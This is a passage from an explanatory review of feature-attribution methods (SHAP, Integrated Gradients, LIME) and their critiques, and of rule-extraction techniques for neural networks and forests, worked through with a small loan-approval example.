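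Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that the usual definition of *v* causes some misleading SHAP scores, and they propose a replacement. Sarpong and Commey more modestly ask researchers to state which version they used.

### Integrated Gradients: following a path

Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose outputs change smoothly. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain why the gradient at the input is not enough. They describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of the input.

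Their solution is to start from a baseline input, move in a straight line to the real input, and add up the gradients along the way. For feature *i*, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the model, *x* is the input and *x′* is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. For the flat function above, the path crosses the part where the function rises, so the feature gets its full contribution of 1.

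The contributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). This property is called completeness, and it corresponds to the efficiency property of Shapley values.

The loan rule jumps between yes and no and has no gradient, but we can write a smooth version:

*F* = income × (1 − arrears × no guarantor)

Each of the three values can now lie anywhere from 0 to 1. When each one is 0 or 1, the formula gives the decisions in the loan table. The baseline is the point where each value is 1/2. The output there is 1/2 × (1 − 1/4) = 3/8, the average approval rate. The refused applicant is the point where all three values are 1.

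On the straight line between them, all three facts have the same value, *t*. The gradient for income is 1 − *t*², and the gradients for arrears and for the missing guarantor are both −*t*². Integrating from 1/2 to 1 gives +5/24, −7/24 and −7/24. These equal the Shapley values exactly because the formula is linear in each fact when the other two stay fixed.

The two methods can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone from 0 leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

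Users also have to choose the baseline. The paper uses a black picture for images, and for text it replaces each word's numerical representation with zeros. It recommends a baseline that has no features and gives an output near zero, so that the contributions describe only the input. This advice is harder to apply to loans, because there is no natural equivalent of a black picture among applicants. If the baseline is the approved applicant with a steady income, no arrears and a guarantor, the contributions are 0, −1/2 and −1/2, the same as in the single-reference Shapley calculation.

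Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Developers can use completeness to check the approximation. If the contributions do not add up to the difference in outputs, they need more steps.

### What exact values cost

Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so every extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. The loan model has eight coalitions, a model with 20 features has 1,048,576, and one with 30 has more than a billion. The value of each coalition is an average that may need many predictions. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above about 20 features.

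Shapley values are easier to compute for some models. If the model is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Tree models are also tractable, because a tree divides all inputs among a limited number of leaves and gives every input in a leaf the same output. TreeSHAP works through the tree and tracks how coalitions reach each leaf, without listing the coalitions one by one.

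TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, that product is 400,000. Calculating Shapley values directly for fifty features would involve about a million billion coalitions, or subsets of features. TreeSHAP's speed is useful to lenders that rely on tree ensembles such as XGBoost.

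No such shortcut exists for models in general. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, with independent features, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. Using the actual distribution of a dataset makes the problem #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the analysis to more versions of SHAP and finds that the difficulty depends on the version, the type of model and the distribution of the data.

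For other models, software usually estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders or coalitions. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes a sample four times as large. In the loan example, an estimate of the arrears value from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.016, and one from 400 orders by about 0.008. Two runs on the same file can therefore give slightly different scores.

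Explaining a decision takes more predictions when the model has more features. With 50 features, each random order requires about 50 new coalition values. If the software averages each value over 100 reference records, 100 orders take around 500,000 predictions to explain a single decision. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer model evaluations than sampling orders directly.

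LIME also has to run the model many times. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain a prediction by a random forest with 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes. Integrated Gradients avoids most of this computation, but it needs gradients, so it cannot be used on a decision tree or on a model that only returns its outputs.

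### Where people use attribution

LIME and SHAP are among the explanation methods that researchers discuss most. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) examined 30 surveys of the field, which together covered more than 100 methods. About 82% of the methods appeared in fewer than five surveys, while LIME and SHAP were among the few that appeared in at least ten. These counts are good evidence of academic attention, but they don't show how many lenders or hospitals use either method.

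*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists uses of SHAP and Integrated Gradients in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. In the clinical-trial work, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study patient eligibility rules. They took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival results, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that this inference is unsafe in general.

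Developers use attribution to find faults in their models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target, such as a protein. Several atoms received identical contributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They also found that, in a separate model that sorted questions by the type of answer needed, the name "charles" pushed the model towards expecting a yes-or-no answer.

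## When do feature attributions mislead?

The attributions for the loan refusal are correct in the sense that anyone who repeats the calculation gets +5/24 for income and −7/24 for each of the other two facts. A reader can still draw false conclusions from them, because a positive number for income doesn't mean a higher income would help, and a number near zero doesn't mean the model ignores a feature. Critics have made this case with a theorem, small counterexamples and experiments. Defenders usually reply that the numbers are right but the user has misread them.

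### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues study what a user can learn from attributions alone about a model's behaviour near one input. The user has to choose between two possible answers about whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when one feature increases or decreases slightly and the others stay fixed.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete.

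The theorem also applies only to families of models that can combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The features must take more than a few values, and the baseline must include something outside the neighbourhood the user is interested in. The theorem doesn't cover the loan model, because its features are all yes-or-no.

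A user may want to use feature attributions to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as income grows. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, however she interprets the attributions, her lowest chance of being right across models where the output rises and her lowest chance across models where it falls add up to at most 1. She could reach that total without the attributions, by tossing a coin (1/2 and 1/2) or by always answering "rises" (1 and 0).

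Two common tasks depend on choices like this. In recourse, an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. In finding spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the output depends on something that should not affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

### Why the theorem holds

The problem appears even in a model with a single feature. The three invented models below give an approval score based only on income, and the score changes linearly between the values shown. The applicant earns $30,000, and the method compares her with a reference applicant who earns $20,000.

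| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (reference) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $25,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $30,000 (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $35,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Attribution to income** | **+0.2** | **+0.2** | **−0.1** |

When income is the only feature, a complete method has to attribute the whole difference between the two applicants to it. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although a pay rise would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. Models A and C behave identically between $25,000 and $35,000, yet their attributions have opposite signs because the models differ at $20,000.

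The general proof uses the same method. For any behaviour near the input and any number, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has that behaviour and gets that number as its attribution. They change the model only away from the input, which affects the average but not that behaviour. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the function of income can be one term in a sum.

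The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy those conditions.

### Does it matter for real models?

A defender of feature attributions can object that this is a worst-case result. Such a model may exist in theory even if no lender ever trains one, and every method in the study recovers the behaviour of a purely linear model exactly.

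Bilodeau and colleagues first consider a simple family of curves, *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution. At *x* = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope of the curve have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. These curves are too simple for the main theorem to apply, so attributions can mislead even for simple models.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five tabular (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks to similar accuracy and computed attributions for 20 test inputs. To determine the correct answer for recourse, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase or a decrease.

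SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, some simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better. These were the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing.

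The image results are weaker evidence than they look, because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature and few people need to know what a single pixel does. The results for tabular data are harder to dismiss, because they come from ordinary training on real data and address a question that a refused applicant might well ask.

### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model on inputs that answer that question. For the refused applicant, this takes three runs, each with a different fact reversed, without averaging over orders or choosing a baseline.

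For a feature with a continuous range, the number of runs depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose it can change by at most *L* for each unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any change of at least ε within a distance δ. Testing *n* random points never produces a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive feature with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

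If *L* is 1, ε is 1% and δ is 5%, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to move together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark covering ten pixels needs roughly 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%. Direct testing by brute force is therefore practical for a loan file, but not for every part of a photograph. It also requires access to the model, which applicants seldom have.

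### Numbers for facts that made no difference

Researchers who use formal logic to explain models raise a separate criticism. Létoffé and colleagues start with sets of features that are sufficient for an output, meaning that the output stays the same as long as those features keep their present values, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

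They then show that SHAP can give zero to a relevant feature and a larger number to an irrelevant one. One of their examples has two features, each either 0 or 1:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | **1** | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The input to explain is the bold row. As long as feature 1 is 1, the output is 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. The average output is 3/4 when we know neither feature, 1 when we know only feature 1, 5/4 when we know only feature 2, and 1 when we know both. The Shapley values are therefore

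- Feature 1: ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0
- Feature 2: ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4

Feature 1 raises the average if we learn its value first and lowers the average by the same amount if we learn its value second. The two effects cancel, so the only feature that matters gets an attribution of zero.

The loan refusal has a milder version of the same problem. The applicant's arrears and lack of a guarantor are together sufficient for refusal, whatever her income, and they are the only minimal sufficient set. Her steady income is therefore irrelevant by this definition, but its Shapley value is +5/24.

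*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an earlier paper in this line of work, suggests that such numbers arise because Shapley's formula counts every coalition of features, including some that should play no part in an explanation. In the loan example, all of the +5/24 comes from coalitions in which we do not yet know both the arrears and the missing guarantor, although the lender's model always has both facts.

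### What the Shapley value does measure

Defenders can reply that a Shapley value was never meant to measure relevance in this logical sense. It measures a feature's average contribution as we learn more about the applicant, and learning that she has a steady income does raise her expected chance of approval. Sarpong and Commey similarly think that when methods disagree, the question of which one is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method rests on different assumptions about what importance means.

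This reply is mathematically correct, but it implies that the number is of little use to the applicant. She has no reason to care how much someone could learn from her income without reading the rest of her file.

The logical definition can mislead her as well. If the lender tells her that her income was irrelevant, she might give up her job while she pays off the arrears, and the model would then refuse her again. Her income was irrelevant to this refusal because two other facts already guaranteed it, but the model approves no one without an income. To learn that, she needs the rule itself or the results of a few more runs of the model.

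Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but redefine a coalition's value as 1 if its features are sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. For the loan refusal, this gives income a score of 0 and each of the other facts 1/2. Comparing the refused applicant with an approved one also gives income a score of 0, but changing the reference does not always help. In the two-feature example, a reference of (0, 0) gives the irrelevant feature a score of 1 and the relevant one only 1/2.

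### How common are the misleading cases?

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges two objections to the early counterexamples. The critics might have picked a few rare cases, and their examples treated a classifier's classes as numbers. Létoffé and colleagues now have examples in which the inputs and outputs are real numbers and the output changes smoothly, and they can produce as many such models as they like. That answers the second objection, but constructed examples, however many, do not establish how often the problem occurs in models that people use.

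*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) tries to shift the burden of proof by calling on researchers to identify the families of classifiers, if any, for which Shapley values are guaranteed not to mislead.

Létoffé and colleagues also compared the rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, a tool that estimates their corrected values, on eleven datasets. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, less than 0.4 for one of census incomes, and 0 for one of handwritten digits. They conclude that the tools' rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for most of the larger datasets. The comparison confirms that the two definitions of importance differ in practice, but it cannot show which ranking is more useful because nobody tested either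 one on a task.

Software can also assign importance to a feature that has no effect under any definition. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, trained small networks to read handwritten digits. Some pixels had no working connection to the rest of the network, so they could not have influenced the result. The researchers ran the standard SHAP software and counted how many of the pixels it marked as relevant were disconnected in this way:

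| Sample size | Computing time | Marked pixels with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 37% |

Much of the problem is probably sampling error, although Kar and colleagues blame SHAP's failure to look inside the network. An exact Shapley value that fills in missing pixels independently would be zero for a disconnected pixel, and the share of errors falls as the sample grows. This should hardly reassure users, since more than a third of the marked pixels were still wrong after a million samples, and the user of an opaque model has no list of disconnected features to check against.

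### Saliency maps and random weights

Researchers working on images found a different fault. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for saliency maps, in which they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, and drew the maps again. A map that describes what the network learned should then change completely.

Some popular kinds of map, such as Guided Backpropagation, barely changed. They still outlined the object in the picture, much like an edge detector, which needs no trained model. People had found these maps convincing because the outlines were in the right place. The plain gradient passed the test, so the result is evidence against particular methods, not against saliency maps as a whole.

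Sanity checks have since become a regular part of evaluation. Sarpong and Commey review them alongside tests in which researchers remove the supposedly important features, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. A method that fails the randomisation check is unsuitable for studying what a network has learned. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is suitable, because a map can change when the weights change and still describe their effect badly.

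### The disagreement problem

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

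Even for the loan model, LIME ranks income first or last depending on the size of the neighbourhood, while SHAP ranks it last. These calculations are all correct, but a loan officer who received two conflicting results without the settings could not tell why they differed.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, think the disagreement reveals a deeper fault. They treat an explanation as a statistic, a short summary of a complicated function, and hold that a statistic is only useful if it clearly answers a question people have. A counterfactual explanation does this by showing what would have to change to get a different prediction. Attribution methods are all meant to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

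Bordt and colleagues contrast this with the theory of computation, where several mathematicians defined what a machine can compute and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. They also accept justifying a definition by listing the properties it must have and proving that only one formula has them all. Supporters of SHAP can claim to have done this, but Shapley's conditions describe a fair division of a total. Someone still has to decide what total to divide and explain why an applicant would learn anything from a fair division of it.

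The choice of software matters too. *We need to explain our explanations*, a paper on Shapley values, reports that different implementations can give significantly different results for the same model and case. It proposes a card on which developers record their settings, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for the same purpose. With this information, a reader could trace a disagreement to its cause, but not necessarily decide which result to use. A party that supplies explanations can also choose an implementation and settings that make its model look innocent.

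Feature attributions can disagree even when everyone uses the same method. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one, so the ranking of the two is arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. In a simulation where two correlated features had equal effects on the outcome, their order in the SHAP ranking flipped about half the time. When one had a slightly larger effect, the order still flipped 48% of the time with one version of the software and 34% with another. A lender whose files record both missed card payments and missed loan payments would do better to report the two together than to rank one above the other.

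### Finding faults in models

Attribution has worked best as a tool for developers. LIME exposed the religion classifier that relied on the word "Posting", and Integrated Gradients led researchers to the design fault in the network for molecules. In both cases the developers knew enough about the subject to see that something was wrong. They could confirm the fault without trusting the attribution, for example by deleting "Posting" from the messages and rerunning the classifier. A misleading attribution would have wasted some of their time but hurt no one.

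However, these are success stories with no comparison group. They don't show how many faults the developers missed, how many false leads they followed, or whether a simpler search would have found the same problems.

The spurious-feature experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues is closer to a controlled test. They moved each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and measured how much the output varied. They counted the model as sensitive to a feature if the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. They then checked whether the features with large positive or negative attributions were the ones the model was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients again did little better than guessing on most of the datasets.

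The experiment is strong evidence against using SHAP to learn the effects of small changes, but weaker evidence about removing a feature altogether. A developer looking for a watermark might object that a 10% change is the wrong test, because a watermark, like the word "Posting" in a message, is either present or absent. The experiment also had no human participants, so it did not test whether an expert could pick out a suspicious feature from a mostly uninformative list.

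In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to judge an explanation's potential before recruiting participants. They specify a decision, the facts that determine the right choice, and the value of each outcome, then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with different information. Someone who could make perfect use of the input would gain nothing from an explanation, because it is computed from the input and the prediction, but it can be valuable to real people if it helps them notice what they would otherwise miss.

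In one example, a doctor who has a patient's chest X-ray must decide whether to order a biopsy. Guo and colleagues calculated how much an ideal decision-maker could learn about the patient's disease from the explanation alone. LIME and SHAP conveyed less than showing the most similar earlier case, and all the explanations conveyed far less than the full patient data. This comparison does not measure how well attributions expose faults in the model, since an attribution can reveal a fault without revealing anything about the disease. To measure that, a developer would have to specify a different decision, such as whether to release the model, and plant known faults for the explanations to reveal.

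## Can a model be rewritten as rules?

Rule extraction reproduces a trained model's behaviour as if-then rules or a decision tree. For the loan model, a good method would return the rule itself, which an applicant could read in full, instead of three attribution numbers. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1980s, and *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods.

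Most methods for rewriting a model as rules belong to two families. Pedagogical methods treat the model as a black box and derive rules from its outputs. Decompositional methods translate the internal parts of a neural network into rules.

### Learning from the model's answers

The simplest pedagogical method takes a few lines of code. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a programmer trains a neural network, collects its predictions for the training data, and fits a decision tree of at most three levels to those predictions. The programmer doesn't use the true labels to fit the tree, because the tree is meant to imitate the network, including its mistakes.

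A tree built this way soon runs short of data, since every split leaves fewer examples in each branch. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this problem with TREPAN, which can ask the network about as many new inputs as it needs. It works as follows:

1. Replace the labels of the training examples with the network's own outputs.
2. Before splitting a branch, check how many examples reach it. If there are too few, generate new ones that meet the branch's conditions and let the network label them.
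3. Choose the test that best separates the network's answers. A test can take the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold".
4. Work next on the leaf with the highest score, which is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf multiplied by the share of those that the tree gets wrong.
5. Stop when the leaves are almost free of errors or the tree reaches a size limit.

On the loan model, TREPAN first tests for a steady income. The model refuses all four files without one, so that leaf needs no further tests. It approves three of the four files with a steady income, so a leaf marked "approve" is wrong for a quarter of them. Half of all the files reach this leaf, so its score is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. TREPAN then splits the leaf by testing for at least one of two conditions, no arrears or a guarantor, and the tree matches the loan rule exactly.

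Craven and Shavlik reported that the decision trees TREPAN extracted from neural networks stayed readable and closely matched the networks. TREPAN needs only a model's answers, so an outside researcher could use it on a lender's model if the lender allowed enough queries.

### Translating a network layer by layer

Decompositional methods need access to the network's internals. Suppose the loan model is a small network with two hidden units. Unit A switches on if the applicant has no arrears or has a guarantor, and unit B switches on if she has a steady income. The network approves her if both units are on. DeepRED, a method by Zilke and colleagues, would work backwards from the output:

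1. Describe the output in terms of the last hidden layer: approve if A and B are on.
2. Describe each condition in terms of the layer before, which here is the input. A is on if there are no arrears or there is a guarantor, and B is on if there is a steady income.
3. Substitute and simplify: approve if there is a steady income AND (no arrears OR a guarantor).

A deeper network requires repeating step 2 for each extra layer. Real units take graded values, so the conditions are thresholds such as "unit 12 is above 0.4", and DeepRED fits decision trees to find them. One condition can become several in the layer below, so the number of rules grows. The 2022 survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* calls DeepRED the first algorithm of this kind for deep networks, but notes that it needs a lot of computation.

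ECLAIRE saves time by treating each hidden layer separately instead of working through the layers in turn. For each one, it learns rules that link the layer's activity to the network's output, then restates their conditions in terms of the inputs. Finally, it pools the rules from all the layers. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the method, reports better accuracy and fidelity than earlier decompositional methods on six tasks, with fewer rules and far less computation.

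Random forests are easier to translate because they already consist of rules. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) explains that each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule that a person may well understand. But a forest of 500 trees with 32 leaves each has 16,000 paths, so an extraction method has to choose a small, representative selection.

### What fidelity leaves out

Researchers usually judge extracted rules by their fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the original model. The table compares four possible rules for the loan model.

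| Extracted rule | Fidelity | Disagreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 5/8 (62.5%) | Refuses all three approved files |
| Approve if steady income | 7/8 (87.5%) | Approves the applicant with arrears and no guarantor |
| Approve if steady income and no arrears | 7/8 (87.5%) | Refuses the applicant with arrears and a guarantor |
| Approve if steady income and (no arrears or a guarantor) | 8/8 (100%) | None |

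The two middle rules have the same fidelity but make opposite mistakes. The only mistake "Approve if steady income and no arrears" makes is to reject applicants whose guarantor should have secured approval. It rejects all of them, so its fidelity is 87.5% overall but zero for that group.

This could stop someone from contesting a wrong decision. For example, a clerk might forget to record an applicant's guarantor, and the model might then refuse her. If the lender shows her the shorter rule, she'll see that she has arrears and conclude that the refusal was correct. The rule doesn't mention guarantors, so she won't know from it to check that entry.

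Fidelity also depends on who applies. If only one applicant in a hundred has a steady income, arrears and a guarantor, the same rule has 99% fidelity, although it still mispredicts the model's decision for every such applicant. A fidelity figure is therefore more useful when researchers also report it by group and outcome.

A rule can also match the model closely but describe the world badly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) to the network's predictions. He measured the fit with *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average.

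| Model | Match with the network | Match with actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear model fitted to actual costs | – | 0.78 |

The imitation matched the network closely but predicted costs worse than an ordinary linear model trained without the network. It copied some of the network's errors but missed the more complicated patterns that made the network accurate.

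In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range. The imitation's fidelity was about 0.65 in both that range and the top 10%. But the imitation predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately at the top, so the fidelity score did not show that the network had become unreliable at high incomes.

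Eshbaugh tested weighted sums rather than rule sets, but the same problem can arise for any explanation fitted to a model's outputs. A refused applicant who wants to know what the lender's software did needs rules that imitate it accurately, but a lender who studies the same rules to learn why people default may learn only about the software's mistakes.

### Rules for a single decision

An applicant may need only the part of the rule that decided her case. In 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had developed LIME, proposed a method called Anchors for finding it. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that almost always leads to the same output. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the anchor *A* must satisfy

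$$P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z\text{ satisfies }A\bigr)\ge\tau$$

Here *z* is an altered copy of the input and τ is a threshold set by the user, such as 0.95. The probability on the left is the anchor's precision, and its coverage is the share of inputs that meet its conditions. Anchors adds one condition at a time and runs the model on altered copies until there is enough statistical confidence that the precision exceeds τ. Among the rules that pass, it searches for the one with the widest coverage.

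| Possible anchor for the refused applicant | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| No guarantor | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Arrears and no guarantor | 1 | 1/4 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the anchor is "arrears and no guarantor". The precision guarantee is statistical and depends on how the software generates the altered copies. If only one in twenty of the copies with arrears had both a steady income and a guarantor, "arrears" alone would reach 95% precision and become the anchor because of its wider coverage. The explanation would no longer include guarantors, even though the model had not changed.

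Formal sufficient reasons avoid this dependence. They are the minimal sufficient sets that logic-based critics of SHAP use to define relevance: the facts in them fix the output, whatever the other facts are. To find one, start with all the applicant's facts and try to drop them one by one:

- Without her steady income, her arrears and lack of a guarantor still guarantee refusal, so drop the income.
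- Without the arrears, the model could approve her, so keep them.
- Without the missing guarantor, the model could approve her, so keep that as well.

The reason is "arrears and no guarantor", the same as the anchor at a high threshold, but now without exceptions.

One decision can have several sufficient reasons. If a loan applicant has arrears, no steady income and no guarantor, her lack of steady income may be enough for refusal, and so may the combination of arrears and no guarantor. The reason the software finds depends on the order in which it tries to drop facts. If the lender tells her only about her income, she may find a steady job, apply again and be refused because she still has arrears and no guarantor.

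Together, sufficient reasons can also form a global explanation. The loan model has two reasons for approval, "steady income and no arrears" and "steady income and a guarantor", and joining them with OR gives the whole rule. A larger model can have too many reasons to list.

### How hard it is to check a rule

Confirming a sufficient reason, or any other extracted rule, requires showing that no input violates it. The loan model has only eight inputs to check. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a rule always holds is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A single counterexample disproves a rule, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm every true rule, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

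This is a worst-case result, so some networks and rules are easy to check. A developer can also settle for a statistical check. If 1,000 randomly chosen files contain no exception, she can be 95% confident that the rule fails for fewer than about 0.3% of such files. She still won't know whether any failures all affect one kind of applicant.

Wurm also proved that no finite set of ordinary if-then rules can fully determine the output of a ReLU network unless the output is constant. Each rule limits the output to some range over a region of inputs, and a slightly different network could obey all the same rules. The theorem concerns exact numerical outputs, such as credit scores. A finite set of rules can still determine every approval and refusal, as it does for the loan model.

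### Recent results on ordinary data

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, tried to combine the speed of pedagogical methods with the closer inspection of decompositional ones. For each class, their method finds the neurons in one hidden layer that respond most selectively to that class and sets a threshold at which each neuron counts as on. Every pattern of on and off neurons that occurs in the class becomes a clause, a list of conditions joined by AND. A decision tree shortens the result, and a last step describes the neurons in terms of the inputs.

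The table gives each method's average fidelity, with the number of clauses in brackets. C5.0 is a pedagogical method that fits a decision tree to the network's outputs, and CGXplain is a newer decompositional method than ECLAIRE.

| Dataset | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NEUROLOGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (4) | 90.3% (11) |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 89.3% (22) | 94.7% (48) | 94.7% (6) | 92.7% (6) |
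| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5) | 92.0% (4) |
| Telescope signals | 85.4% (58) | 87.4% (392) | 91.5% (7) | 90.8% (6) |

The XOR result is the best evidence here for looking inside the network. In that dataset, the label depends on whether exactly one of two numbers is high, and neither number predicts the label by itself. C5.0 picks one test at a time, so it had no basis for starting with either number and did little better than guessing. The three methods that used the network's hidden layers all reached at least 90%.

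NEUROLOGIC's main advantages are short rules and speed. It took 6 seconds on the receptor data, compared with 124 for ECLAIRE and 463 for CGXplain. It did best relative to the other three methods on tumour type, where its rules were right for 90.7% of patients and theirs were right for fewer. However, a rule that always named the common type would have been right for about 91.3%, because only 8.7% of those patients had the rarer type.

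*CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) presents another recent method, designed to extract a small number of short rules from any model. On a credit dataset, it produced about 12 rules with four or five conditions each, and their average fidelity was 87.5%. An older method, C4.5-PANE, needed about 205 rules to reach 86.2%.

CORTEX's fidelity on new applicants is probably lower than reported. Kopanja and colleagues fitted the rules to the test data, and they seem to have measured fidelity on the same files, because an ordinary decision tree scored 100% on all eight of their datasets. A large enough tree can memorise the files it was fitted to.

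### Rules from language models

Language models are much harder to rewrite as rules because they have many more parts and take text as input, not a fixed list of facts. Geng and colleagues applied NEUROLOGIC to DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, which sorted tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules about neurons in its last layer, the sixth, classified 80.58% of the tweets correctly, almost the same as the model's 80.59%. Rules about neurons in the first layer classified only 38.92% correctly.

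Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than high fidelity, because the rules and the model could still disagree on up to 39% of the tweets if they made their mistakes on different ones. The rules also refer to neurons, which mean nothing to most readers. When the researchers translated the main rule for sadness into keywords such as "sad", "lost" and "nightmare", the keywords scored only 0.499 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. That was better than the 0.297 scored by an existing dictionary of emotional words, but the keywords still missed much of what the model does.

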